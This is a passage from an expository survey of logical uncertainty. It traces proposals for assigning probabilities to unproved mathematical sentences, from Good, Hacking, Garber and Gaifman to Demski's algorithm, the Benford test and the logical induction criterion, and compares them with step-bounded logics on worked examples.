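The result therefore depends on how the machine receives the set. Lopez-Wild uses the order topology, which encodes a set by listing sets that it includes and sets that include it, and he states the theorem for every countably generated algebra. This seems too broad. One such algebra contains only the finite sets of numbers and the sets that leave out finitely many numbers. Each has a finite description, such as "everything except 3 and 8", so a program can compute the lottery by answering 0 for the finite sets and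 1 for the others, though the lottery is still not countably additive. The argument works best for a reasoner that learns about an infinite set one member at a time.

The theorem restricts which coherent credences a computable agent can have, but doesn't forbid them all. It also doesn't bear directly on the impossibility proof. The dispute over additivity doesn't arise there because, as Mercier and colleagues note, a sentence cannot join infinitely many alternatives with "or". Lopez-Wild's principle that a norm cannot bind agents who could not follow it even in theory is more relevant. He applies it to finite additivity and concludes that bounded agents, who should be coherent, should have countably additive credences. If we apply the principle to the impossibility proof, coherence over all of arithmetic is not a norm for any computer or, presumably, any person.

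### Loosening the laws

If a limited reasoner cannot satisfy the ordinary laws of probability, those laws must be changed. Philosophers began proposing changes well before anyone worked on algorithms for logical uncertainty, and each proposal drops one of the assumptions in the impossibility proof.

In *Corroboration, Explanation, Evolving Probability, Simplicity and a Sharpened Razor* (1968), the statistician I. J. Good described evolving probabilities, which can change through thought alone. Logical relations constrain them only once the agent has worked those relations out. Good later used chess as an example. The rules already determine whether a position is a win for White, but a player can reasonably call it 70% likely and raise this to 90% after thinking ahead a few more moves. The main objection is that Good's rule allows credences to change but gives little guidance on what they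 should be beforehand. A player who moves from 70% to 5% and back without finding anything new also has evolving probabilities. Bayes' theorem can't supply the missing rule, because ordinary probability theory gives every logical truth probability 1 from the start and so can't represent learning one.

Hacking's 1967 paper, which took up Savage's complaint about the digit of pi, keeps the laws of probability but applies them to what is personally possible instead of what is logically possible. Something is personally possible for an agent if she doesn't know it to be false, and her knowledge need not be closed under any rule of inference. For someone who hasn't calculated the digit, all ten values are personally possible, and she may give each a credence of 0.1. Her bets count against her only if she would lose in every case she regards as open.

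Ellery Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990), replied that Hacking's standard excuses any incoherence the agent has not noticed. Suppose someone is 80% confident of rain and 30% confident of rain or snow, and has never compared the two. The standard permits this combination because she does not know it is a mistake. It lets her miss trivial consequences as freely as remote ones, just as unrestricted impossible worlds do.

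Daniel Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) started from the puzzle of how evidence scientists already know can support a new theory. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way that Newton's theory couldn't explain. When Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity predicts the drift, physicists took this as strong support for the theory. But they were already certain of the drift, so updating on it could not change their confidence in the theory. They had learned that the theory implies the drift, which a logically omniscient agent would have known from the start.

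Garber's solution is to use a local language, made for the problem at hand, in which "theory H implies evidence E" is a simple sentence without internal structure. The agent can be uncertain of it as she might be of a coin toss. One added law connects the sentence to its meaning, namely that H and "H implies E" together have the same probability as H, E and "H implies E" together. To see how this helps, let H have credence 0.2. Suppose that the agent gives "H implies E" credence 0.5 if H is true and 0.25 if it is false. When she discovers the implication, Bayes' theorem raises her credence in H to

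(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 1/3,

although she was certain of E throughout.

Garber's proposal removes the omniscience that caused the puzzle about Mercury. The main objection is that it leaves much of the rest, because the agent is still omniscient about truth-functional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". She must give credence 1 to every sentence that is true whatever the truth values of its simple parts. A program can always decide whether a sentence is of this kind, so the impossibility proof no longer applies. But a truth table for 100 simple sentences has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ rows, and a computer that checked a billion billion rows per second would need some 40,000 years. There are cleverer methods, but no known method is fast in every case.

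Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) limits the agent's credences to a finite set of sentences. The credences have to respect only those deductions in which every line belongs to the set. If the set contains A, "if A then B" and B, an agent certain of the first two must also be certain of the third. But if the calculation of a digit of pi runs through thousands of lines outside the set, the agent may hold credence 0.1 in each possible digit.

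Gaifman's example of a reasoner who needs such leniency is Marin Mersenne, who believed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime. Frank Nelson Cole showed in 1903 that it is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Mersenne's belief, together with his other beliefs about multiplication, therefore implied that 0 = 1, but it would be silly to conclude that all his credences were worthless. He had not considered the sentences in that derivation.

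This is probably the best of the four repairs, since it requires competence only within the set. But the results depend on the choice of set. Adding the missing lines of the calculation to the set forces the credence in a digit from 0.1 to 0 or 1, though the agent has learned nothing about the world. The set plays a role similar to that of the rules and budget in a step-bounded logic, and someone has to choose it for each agent. The constraints also do not favour 0.1 over 0.9 for a digit whose calculation lies outside the set.

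### Credences that improve over time

The algorithmic approach drops a different assumption, that a program must output its final credence in a sentence. The program instead outputs a series of credences that improve as it computes for longer. *Logical Prior Probability* (Demski 2012) gave an early algorithm. It defines the ideal credences using a process that lists random sentences one after another, discarding any that contradict the earlier ones. Short sentences come up more often than long ones. The credence in A is the probability that A eventually appears on the list. These credences are coherent. For example, a provable sentence never contradicts the list, so it will eventually appear and has credence 1.

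No program can follow this procedure exactly, because it would have to recognise every contradiction. Demski therefore approximates it in rounds. In each round the program builds a random list until either A or "not A" turns up. After adding a sentence, it searches for a contradiction for a limited time and removes the sentence if it finds one. It then adds one to the count for whichever of the two turned up, and searches longer in the next round. Both counts start at 1, so the first estimate is 0.5. If A turns up in three of the first eight rounds, the estimate is 4/10. Every contradiction takes a finite time to find, so lists with undetected contradictions become rarer, and the estimate converges to the ideal credence.

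Demski's program treats a theorem whose proof is too long for the current search just like an unprovable sentence, evaluating it by how well it fits the evidence. He rightly considers this reasonable for a limited reasoner. He also admits that observing more and more instances of a general claim does not bring its credence to 1. Satisfying Gaifman's condition would fix this, but the result of Mercier and colleagues means that no limit-computable credences can do so while remaining coherent with arithmetic, so the problem is not specific to his algorithm.

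The more serious weakness is that convergence guarantees nothing about the estimates along the way. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein et al., 2016) describes a program that gives arbitrary credences to a claim about a computation until it has run the computation, and then switches to 0 or 1. Its credences converge to coherent ones, but they become sensible only after the computation has settled the claim. The natural way to add a step budget to probability theory is to require credence 1 in every theorem with a proof of at most n steps. This doesn't help, because it constrains only the sentences that the program has already settled.

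### The Benford test

How can we judge a credence in something that nobody has calculated? Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, propose a test case in which one answer is clearly better than the rest. It uses Benford's law, on which the first digit of many naturally occurring numbers is d with probability

log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

Under Benford's law, the first digit is 1 with frequency log₁₀(2), or about 0.30103, and 9 with frequency about 0.046. The law provably holds for the powers of 3. A number's first digit depends only on the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm, and it is 1 when that part lies between 0 and 0.30103. Each further power of 3 adds log₁₀(3), about 0.4771, to the logarithm. Because log₁₀(3) is irrational, the fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1.

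The Benford test uses a rapidly growing sequence of powers of 3. The first is 3³ = 27 and the second is 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of 3s, each the exponent of the one below, more than seven trillion levels high. Garrabrant and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever know its first digit. A program passes the test if, under a fixed limit on its running time, its credence that the k-th number starts with a 1 converges to 0.30103 as k grows. Arithmetic determines whether each number starts with a 1, but 0.30103 is the only reasonable credence for a reasoner who cannot do the calculation.

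Two qualifications apply. Nobody has proved that this particular sequence follows Benford's law, and a program could pass by having 0.30103 written into its code. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore generalise the test to any sequence of sentences that looks like the tosses of a biased coin to every fast program. It isn't enough that a fraction p of the sentences is true. "k is even" is true for half of all numbers, but 0.5 would be a foolish credence in "2 is even". So they also require that no fast program can pick out a subsequence with a noticeably different proportion of truths. If a program described in b bits picks out m sentences, the proportion of truths among them must differ from p by less than

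c × b × √(log log m) / √m,

where c is a constant. The bound shrinks just slowly enough that a real biased coin would stay within it.

They then give an algorithm that passes the generalised test by finding the proportion that best fits the related sentences it has already had time to settle. As one adds more and more double negations to a theorem, the algorithm's credence in it converges to 1. They could not say whether its credences in undecided sentences converge at all. The credences of Demski's algorithm do converge to sensible limits, but nothing guarantees that they are sensible before then, whereas this algorithm behaves well on uncalculated digits.

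### Inductive coherence

Inductive coherence goes some way towards connecting the two. Write M_t(φ) for the credence that a program gives to φ at stage t of its reasoning. A sequence of sentences is quickly computable if a program can write out the t-th sentence within a time that is polynomial in t. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues call the credences inductively coherent when they meet three conditions:

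1. The credence in a contradiction converges to 0.
2. If a sequence φ_t is quickly computable, and each sentence in it provably implies the next, then M_t(φ_t) converges.
3. If three sequences are quickly computable, and for each t one can prove that exactly one of φ_t, ψ_t and χ_t is true (without necessarily being able to prove which), then M_t(φ_t) + M_t(ψ_t) + M_t(χ_t) converges to 1.

The program faces a new sentence at every stage. Writing down the t-th sentence takes little time, but the shortest proof that settles it may be far too long for the program to find by stage t, so the program can't wait for proofs.

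Suppose some fast method generates an endless sequence of theorems φ_t with very long proofs. In the third condition, let ψ_t and χ_t both be a fixed contradiction. One can prove that exactly one of the three sentences, φ_t, is true, so their credences must sum to 1 in the limit. By the first condition, the credence in the contradiction goes to 0, so M_t(φ_t) converges to 1. The program therefore has to learn to assign the method's theorems credences near 1 before it can prove them individually. By a similar argument, its credences in "f(t) outputs 0" and "f(t) outputs 1" will in the limit sum to at most 1, even if it never has time to run f on t by stage t.

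The same conditions make the credences coherent in the limit. A sequence that repeats one sentence forever is quickly computable, so the conditions also cover each individual sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues also construct an inductively coherent algorithm by modifying Demski's.

These are all asymptotic guarantees. They don't give a stage by which the program's credences will reflect a given pattern, and computing a single credence at one stage may take exponential time or worse. The conditions also concern logical patterns such as exclusion and equivalence, not frequencies, so they don't obviously require a credence of 0.30103 in the Benford sentences. The logical induction criterion, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in the same year, replaces such lists of conditions with a single requirement about betting.

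## How does logical induction assign probabilities to unproved sentences?

Logical induction adapts an old argument for the laws of probability. Suppose someone has credence 0.8 in rain and 0.3 in rain or snow, and will trade at those prices. She pays 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and sells a ticket worth $1 if it rains or snows for 30 cents. She is now 50 cents down and can't win it back, because whenever her ticket pays out, she owes the same amount on the one she sold. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable at the agent's credences but together guarantee a loss. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used Dutch books to argue that credences should obey the laws of probability, since credences that violate them always leave an agent open to one.

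Limited reasoners can't meet this standard because, as Eells noted in 1990, the bookie only needs to know a logical fact that the agent does not. For example, anyone who has looked up the 87,653rd digit of pi can win for certain against someone who gives each of the ten possible digits a credence of 0.1. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore limited the bookie in their 2016 paper. Their reasoner may lose some bets to people who know more, but no betting strategy that a fast program can work out should win an unlimited amount from it while risking only a limited amount.

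### Theorems and prices

The reasoner receives theorems from a deductive process, a computable procedure that lists sentences over time. By day t it has listed a finite set D_t, and it never removes a sentence from the list. For example, D_t could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most t characters. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the process to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database.

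Each day the reasoner also publishes its credences, which a program computes. As before, M_t(φ) is the credence in φ on day t, but it is now also the price in dollars of a share in φ. A share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, and the reasoner must buy or sell any number of shares at that price.

The credences have to be written out because a reasoner may be able to deduce something it does not yet believe. Most people know at once that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they have to count when the row of ones is long. Step-bounded logics likewise separate believing p (Bp) from being able to believe it after n steps of reasoning (⟨n⟩Bp).

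### Traders

A trader is a rule that produces a trading strategy for each day. The strategy is a formula for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given all the prices up to and including that day's. For example, a strategy might buy the cheaper of φ and "not not φ" and sell the other, trading a number of shares equal to the price difference in dollars. If φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 55, it buys 0.15 shares of φ and sells the same amount of "not not φ", gaining 2.25 cents whether or not φ is true.

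The trader must write down its formula for day t in a time polynomial in t, such as t² or t¹⁰ steps, so it can compute for longer each day. The formula can use prices, fractions, addition, multiplication, maxima and a form of division that never divides by zero. These operations make the number of shares vary continuously with the prices, so a formula can't buy a whole share at every price below 50 cents and sell a whole share at 50.

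If traders' orders did not have to vary continuously with prices, no reasoner could meet the criterion. Arithmetic can describe programs, including the one that sets the prices, so it can express a sentence χ equivalent to "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". A trader could then buy a share of χ whenever its price is below 50 cents and sell one otherwise. At 49 cents, χ is true and the trader gains 51 cents. At 50 cents, χ is false and the trader gains 50 cents. The reasoner loses in the same way at every other price. A continuous trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must do neither at some price in between, and the reasoner can choose that price. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the restriction as traders seeing prices only to a finite precision.

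### Worlds and exploitation

To measure how well a trader is doing, we have to value its shares in sentences that have not yet been proved or disproved. Garrabrant and colleagues do this using worlds, each of which labels every sentence true or false. A world is consistent with D_t if it makes every sentence in D_t true and respects the meanings of "and", "or", "not" and "if".

These worlds can be impossible in other ways, because a world treats a sentence that begins "for every number" as a single unit. On an early day, there may be a world in which Goldbach's conjecture is true but 100 is not the sum of two primes. The deductive process rules out this world once it lists the theorem that 100 is the sum of two primes, or the theorem that the conjecture implies this.

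On each day t, a trader's holdings, counting cash paid and received, have a value in each world consistent with D_t, the theorems proved by that day. A trader exploits the reasoner if these values, over all days and worlds, are bounded below but not above.

A trader can exploit the market even if none of its shares ever pays out. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Until the theorem "φ or ψ" appears, there may be a world in which both are false and the trader has lost $5. Afterwards, at least one of them is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is at least $5 ahead. If the prices never change, the trader can repeat the purchase forever.

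The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the reasoner. A computable sequence of credences that meets it is a logical inductor.

### A trader with six dollars

Suppose a fast program writes one theorem of arithmetic each day, and the theorem written on day t is proved on day 10t. The reasoner sees no pattern in these theorems and gives each new one a credence of 0.60.

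A trader starts with $6. On day 1 it buys ten shares of that day's theorem at 60 cents each. The theorem is proved on day 10, making the shares worth $10. The trader then puts the $10 into the theorem from day 10, buying about 16.7 shares, which are worth $16.67 on day 100. Each round multiplies its money by 1/0.60, or 5/3, so after ten rounds it has about $992. It never risks more than the original $6, because later purchases use only the proceeds from earlier ones.

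If the reasoner's credence in new theorems stayed at 0.60, the trader's wealth would grow without limit, so the reasoner would not be a logical inductor. At a constant credence of 0.95, the trader's wealth would still grow by a factor of 1/0.95 per round, doubling about every 14 rounds. The trader can exploit any fixed gap below 1 in the same way, so a logical inductor's credence in new theorems must converge to 1.

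The credence need not reach 1, however. If the trader's successive purchases cost 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, its money grows by factors of 2, 4/3, 8/7 and so on, whose product is only about 3.5. The criterion allows the reasoner to lose a little each time because its total loss is limited.

Correction can also be very slow. The tenth round of the example ends on day 10¹⁰, because the trader's money is tied up until each proof arrives. If the proofs took longer, the trader would need even longer to profit.

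### How to construct a logical inductor

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process by describing a program that computes one. They first show how to set prices that a single trader cannot exploit, then combine all the traders into one.

Suppose the reasoner faces one trader and can read its formula for the day. Take any list of prices for the sentences in the formula. Adjust each price by adding the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or subtracting the number it would sell. Replace any result above 1 with 1 and any below 0 with 0. This adjustment is continuous because the trader's formula is. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that every continuous function from a finite-dimensional cube to itself maps at least one point to itself. The adjustment therefore leaves some list of prices unchanged.

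The trader cannot profit at those prices. It buys shares of a sentence only at a price of $1, since otherwise the adjustment would raise the price, and a share that costs $1 can't make money. Similarly, it sells shares only at a price of $0.

For example, suppose the trader buys 2 × (0.7 − p) shares of a sentence at price p, so it sells when p is above 0.7. The adjustment changes p to 1.4 − p, capped at 1. The only price it leaves unchanged is 0.7, where the trader neither buys nor sells. If the trader instead buys one share at any price, the only price left unchanged is 1.

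The exact fixed-point prices may not all be fractions, so the program searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the trader can gain at most 1/2ᵗ dollars on day t, whichever sentences are true. The trader's total gain therefore never exceeds $1.

The reasoner must avoid being exploited by any of infinitely many traders. Adding up their orders would not work, because one trader's unlimited losses could offset another's unlimited gains. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore give each trader a budget. A trader with a budget of b dollars has its trades scaled down whenever they could bring its losses above b dollars in some world consistent with the theorems proved so far. The budget doesn't affect a trader that would never lose that much, so if a trader exploits the reasoner, its version with a large enough budget does too.

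The program can list all the polynomial-time traders by pairing every possible program with every polynomial and running each program for only as many steps as its polynomial allows. It adds up these traders' trades at all budgets, with weights that shrink along the list. If trader k with budget b has weight 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, for instance, the traders' combined losses can never exceed $2. Each day, the program includes more of the traders and sets prices against the combined trader.

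Suppose some polynomial-time trader could exploit these prices. Its version with a large enough budget would gain without limit, and the other components of the combined trader could lose at most $2 in total, so the combined trader would also gain without limit. But the prices keep the combined trader's gains below $1, so no polynomial-time trader can exploit them.

### Credences in a single sentence

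The criterion mentions only betting, but Garrabrant and colleagues derive many other properties from it. Their proofs usually assume that the credences lack a property and describe a trader who could profit from its absence. The simplest such traders switch abruptly between buying and not buying. The full proofs replace them with traders whose purchases vary continuously with price, who might buy nothing at 40 cents, half a share at 39.5 and a whole share at 39.

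By the convergence theorem, the credence M_t(φ) in every sentence φ approaches a limit, M_∞(φ), as t grows. If some credence had no limit, it would keep swinging, say, from below 0.4 to above 0.6. A trader could then buy a share each time the price fell below 40 cents, sell it when the price rose above 60, and make at least 20 cents on every swing.

Limit coherence is the theorem that these limits obey the laws of probability. Every theorem has M_∞ equal to 1, every refutable sentence has M_∞ equal to 0, and if the theory proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then

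M_∞(φ or ψ) = M_∞(φ) + M_∞(ψ).

If the credences in φ, ψ and "φ or ψ" settled at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, a trader could sell a share of "φ or ψ" for 80 cents and buy one share each of φ and ψ for 70 cents total. Once the deductive process rules out the worlds in which both φ and ψ are true, the two shares bought are worth exactly as much as the one sold. The trader keeps 10 cents and can repeat the trade every day.

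The non-dogmatism theorem states that the limiting probability M_∞(φ) is below 1 unless the theory proves φ, and above 0 unless the theory refutes φ. To see why it stays above 0, suppose that the theory does not refute φ but the reasoner's probability for φ, which is also the price of a share in φ, falls towards 0. A trader buys one share when the price drops below 1/2, another when it drops below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. It accumulates an unlimited number of shares for less than $1 in total. Since the theory never refutes φ, there is always a consistent world in which φ is true and every share is worth $1, so the trader exploits the reasoner.

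This proof depends on the decision to value shares in every remaining world. If the theory also fails to prove φ, the shares never pay out, and they are always worthless in some remaining world. Someone who thinks a trader makes money only when it is ahead in every remaining world would not accept that this trader has exploited the reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues do count this as exploitation. Their theorem gives sensible results for undecidable sentences, but those results depend partly on this definition.

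Non-dogmatism also limits what a logical inductor can learn from examples. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the theory can't prove this in general. Running the program on any particular input proves the claim for that input, so the credence in each instance goes to 1. The credence in the general claim must stay below 1 in the limit because the theory doesn't prove it. Gaifman's condition would require that limit to be 1, so logical inductors violate it, as any computable reasoner with coherent limits must.

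The limiting probabilities also have a lower bound, which is higher for simpler sentences. Let κ be the length in bits of the shortest input that makes a fixed universal machine output φ. If the theory doesn't refute φ, then M_∞(φ) is at least C × 2^(−κ), where C is a positive constant that is the same for every sentence. Each extra ten bits lowers this bound by a factor of about a thousand.

Credences on individual days can be much less coherent than these limits. The credence in φ given ψ is the credence in "φ and ψ" divided by the credence in ψ. On day 17, a logical inductor might have credence 0.12 in "φ and ψ" and 0.01 in ψ, which would make the conditional credence 12. Garrabrant and colleagues cap conditional credences at 1 and prove that the resulting sequence is still a logical inductor, for the theory with ψ added as an axiom.

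### Credences in new sentences

The credences of Demski's earlier algorithm also become coherent in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues regard the main advantage of logical induction as its ability to assign reasonable credences before proofs are found. To measure this, they look at the credence on day t in the t-th sentence of a sequence, which must be quickly computable, as in the conditions for inductive coherence.

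Provability induction is the theorem that, for an efficiently computable sequence of sentences φ_t, M_t(φ_t) converges to 1 if every φ_t is a theorem and to 0 if every φ_t is refutable. The proof of the first case uses a trader who buys only when the price is below 1 − ε for some small fixed ε. If the price were below 1 − ε infinitely often, the trader would profit by at least ε per share infinitely often.

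A logical inductor can become confident in sentences long before they are proved. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes so long that the deductive process can't confirm its output on input t until day 2ᵗ. The sentence "the output on input t is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write and true for every t, so the inductor's credence in it on day t converges to 1 as t grows. The gap between day t and the day of confirmation also grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting new ones whose proofs were out of reach.

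The choice of one sentence per day is arbitrary. The even-numbered and odd-numbered sentences of a quickly computable sequence each form a quickly computable sequence, so the theorem covers two sentences per day and, by similar arguments, any polynomial number.

A related theorem extends the third condition for inductive coherence from three sentences to any fixed number k. If the theory can prove, for each t, that exactly one of the k sentences for day t is true, then the sum of a logical inductor's credences in them on that day approaches 1 as t grows. Logical inductors also satisfy the other two conditions.

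Garrabrant and colleagues define unpredictability precisely for sequences without a pattern. Their definition uses weightings, which give each sentence in a sequence a weight between 0 and 1. The weights must add up to infinity and be quick to compute, with formulas that may depend continuously on the reasoner's prices. A sequence of decidable sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if, under every such weighting, the weighted proportion of true sentences converges to p. No fast method can then pick out a part of the sequence with a different proportion of truths, as in the generalised Benford test.

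"Logical Induction" proves that the price M_t(φ_t) converges to p for every quickly computable sequence of sentences that is pseudorandom with frequency p, meaning that the proportion of truths tends to p under every permitted weighting. If the price were below p − ε infinitely often, a trader could buy on those days. Choosing those days is itself a permitted weighting, so the proportion of truths among the sentences it bought would still be p, and it would make at least ε per share on average. The trader would also have to keep its unsettled bets small enough that a run of false sentences couldn't use up its stake.

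*Logical Induction* considers the claim that the Ack(t,t)-th digit of pi is a 7, where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(4,4) is far too large to write out. If no fast method predicts these digits, the credence in this claim on day t converges to 0.1. If a share that pays $1 when the claim is true sold for 8 cents, a trader would gain an average of 2 cents by buying it, and at 12 cents the trader would gain the same by selling. The theorem behind this result would also give 0.30103 in the Benford test, a value that inductive coherence did not clearly require. Both results are conditional, because nobody has proved that either sequence is pseudorandom in this sense.

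In some unpredictable sequences of sentences, the proportion of true sentences never settles. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the sentences in a block are true if a late digit of pi chosen for that block is even, and false otherwise. The best credence in each sentence is 0.5. But after a block of 1,000 true sentences, at least 90% of all the sentences so far are true, and after a false block of 10,000, at most 10% are. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a more general version of the theorem that still gives 0.5 here. It uses only weightings that put limited weight on the sentences that appear before the truth of earlier ones becomes known.

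This example also shows why it is hard to judge a reasoner by its record. Ideally, about 80% of the sentences given credence 0.8 would be true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for logical inductors whenever the proportion of truths among those sentences converges. When it does not, as with the blocks, they can only show that the proportion repeatedly comes close to 80%, and it may be far from 80% in between.

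### Running time and speed of convergence

The construction uses an enormous amount of computation because it finds prices by trying lists of fractions one after another. If the traders order shares in 20 sentences one day, there are about 10⁴⁰ possible lists even when prices are limited to whole cents. The method in the paper checks each list against every combination of truth values for the sentences, which is about a million combinations. The number of traders and the required precision both grow every day.

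Some of this computing time is unavoidable, because a logical inductor whose theory can describe programs must be slower than the traders it withstands. Suppose its prices took only polynomial time to compute. For each day t, let χ_t be a sentence that says its own price on day t is below 50 cents. A trader could compute the price in advance, then buy one share if it was below 50 cents and sell one otherwise. The order would be a fixed number, so the continuity rule would not prevent it, and the trader would make at least 50 cents each time.

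The polynomial limit is optional. Garrabrant and colleagues note that if the traders had only t² steps on day t, for example, the resulting inductors would be faster but "dumber".

Logical induction's guarantees give no useful bound on how long the credences take to become reasonable. Provability induction guarantees that for every margin ε there is a day after which M_t(φ_t) stays above 1 − ε, but that day could be very late. The criterion alone guarantees nothing about any particular day, because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's credences on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. For example, one could set every credence to 0 for the first trillion days and still satisfy the criterion.

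A better analysis could give bounds for particular algorithms and particular sequences, but not a general bound for the limits M_∞. No program can calculate, for every sentence of arithmetic and every margin, a day after which the credence stays within that margin of its limit. Such a program would let us compute the limits to any accuracy by waiting until that day. This is impossible because the limits are coherent, and the proof in the previous section shows that no program can compute coherent probabilities to any accuracy.

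Mercier and colleagues prove the stronger result that no program can approximate coherent credences over arithmetic, such as M_∞, by estimates that only rise toward them. A program that did this for every sentence would do it for both φ and "not φ", and because these credences sum to 1, the two rising estimates would determine both to any accuracy.

### Drawbacks and later work

Garrabrant and colleagues list three drawbacks of their algorithm: it uses its resources inefficiently, its good properties hold only asymptotically or in the limit, and it does not choose which sentences to work on. The deductive process and the traders determine that, and the algorithm can't concentrate on the sentence that matters for a decision. Savage's question about paying to compute a digit of pi therefore remains open.

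Garrabrant and colleagues also compare logical inductors with seventeen requirements collected from earlier work. Logical inductors meet the first twelve, though the researchers accept that people may disagree about how well, since some hold only in the long run. Logical inductors fail three others, which are Gaifman's condition, efficiency, and the requirement to direct their reasoning towards decisions. The researchers call the last two cases "interesting but unclear". One is answering questions such as "what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false?", and the other is the problem of old evidence, the puzzle about Mercury's orbit that Garber tried to solve. In their shorter 2017 paper, they add that the way the algorithm updates its beliefs is not very transparent. One can prove that its credences will improve, but it's hard to say why a particular credence changed on a particular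 day.

Later work has mostly developed alternatives. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) concerns bets on sentences that no finite calculation can settle. The twin prime conjecture seems to be one, since neither finding more twin primes nor failing to find any would settle it. The paper proves that no computable rule can value shares in all such sentences so that the values converge to 1 for the true ones and 0 for the false ones. Logical inductors avoid this obstacle because their credences converge to 1 only for provable sentences and to 0 only for refutable ones. For the rest, they converge to something in between, whether or not the sentence is true.

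*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) offers another alternative, an algorithm with a much better running time. If each hypothesis takes time of order g(t), the whole algorithm takes time of order g(t) × q(t), where q can grow as slowly as one likes. It keeps only a finite number of hypotheses active at any time. However, the algorithm chooses between options, so it is not simply a faster way to compute credences for all the sentences of arithmetic.

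Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, still presents the criterion in its 2016 form, as "one answer" to the question of how to assign something like probabilities to unproved statements. His example is an agent that meets an unfamiliar program and must estimate what the program will do before a proof is available. A proof search with a fixed budget either finds the required proof or does not, whereas a logical inductor would give the agent a credence to use in the meantime.

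## What does each approach say about the same unsettled question?

We can compare the two approaches most directly by applying both to the same four questions. The step-bounded agent is a reasoner of Bjerring and Skipper's type with only one world open, so ⟨n⟩Bp is true exactly when her beliefs n-entail p. The logical inductor receives theorems from a deductive process that starts from the same axioms, and outputs its credences each day.

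### A chain of ten conditionals

In a step-bounded logic, suppose an agent believes p0 and the ten conditionals p0→p1, …, p9→p10, and can apply only modus ponens, at most five times. She can come to believe p5 but not p10. She can reach p10 only if she can apply the rule at least ten times.

Suppose the inductor's deductive process lists the same eleven sentences on day 1. Every world consistent with this list respects the meaning of "if", so p10 is true in all of them. A share in p10 therefore counts as worth $1 from day 1, although nobody has derived p10. This valuation takes every truth-functional consequence into account, as Garber's agent does, but the inductor's credences need not. The credence in p10 must converge to 1 because p10 is a theorem, but the criterion sets no deadline. It also does not require the credence in p5 to rise before the credence in p10, so the credences need not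 reflect how many steps each conclusion takes.

The inductor is more useful if the chain never ends. Suppose the axioms are p0 and every conditional p0→p1, p1→p2 and so on, and the process lists one new conditional each day. The sentence with index 10t is quick to write down and is always a theorem. By provability induction, the inductor's credence in it on day t converges to 1, although nine-tenths of the conditionals needed to derive it have not yet appeared. A step-bounded agent could not derive it from the conditionals listed by day t, however large its budget.

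### A remote digit of pi

The question is whether the Ack(t,t)-th digit of pi is a 7, where t is large. Suppose the agent believes the axioms of arithmetic and has a complete set of inference rules. Let N be the smallest number of steps needed to prove or refute the claim. With fewer than N steps, she can reach neither the claim nor its negation, and the logic has no way to represent her finding one more likely than the other. With N or more steps, she can reach exactly one of them.

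Nobody knows N for such a digit. It seems safe to assume that N is enormous, but that means assuming no short proof exists, and there are far too many shorter proofs to check them all.

Assuming no fast method predicts these digits, the inductor's credence on day t in the claim about the Ack(t,t)-th digit converges to 0.1 as t grows. Its credence in any one claim eventually goes to 0 or 1, as the deductive process settles it. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that an inductor can't delay its learning indefinitely. If, for every large t, its credence in the claim for day t will reach at least 0.1 on that day or later, then for large t that credence must already be close to 0.1, or higher, on day t.

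### Theorems with ever longer proofs

A fast program can write out, one per day, a family of theorems whose proofs grow quickly. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which the deductive process needs 1 day to prove the first theorem, 10 days to prove the second and 100 days to prove the third. If this pattern continues, it proves the tenth on day one billion.

To give the step-bounded agent a fair chance, suppose she has a budget of t steps on day t, and the proofs take 1, 10, 100 and so on steps. On day 1,000 she can reach the first four theorems. She is right about all four, but in the logic she has no opinion about the other 996 that have come up by then. If the general claim had a proof, she could prove it once and instantiate it to cover the rest. So the interesting case is where each instance has a proof but the general claim does not.

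The inductor's credence in the t-th theorem on day t converges to 1. By another result in the 2016 paper, the lowest credence that the t-th theorem receives on day t or any later day also converges to 1, so the inductor's credence in late theorems stays close to 1 even before they are proved. But this guarantee covers only sufficiently late members of the family, and it doesn't specify how late they must be.

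### A sentence that the theory never decides

The last question concerns the sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent", meaning that no proof from its axioms ends in a contradiction. Gödel showed that if Peano arithmetic proves no falsehoods, it neither proves nor refutes this sentence. An agent who starts from these axioms and uses sound rules can therefore derive neither the sentence nor its negation, however many steps she takes.

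At any particular budget, the logic treats the undecidable sentence the same way as the digit of pi. A budget of a million steps leaves both questions open, and the logic doesn't show that more steps could settle only the digit. The difference appears only when the modeller considers every budget at once, which requires knowing that the sentence is undecidable.

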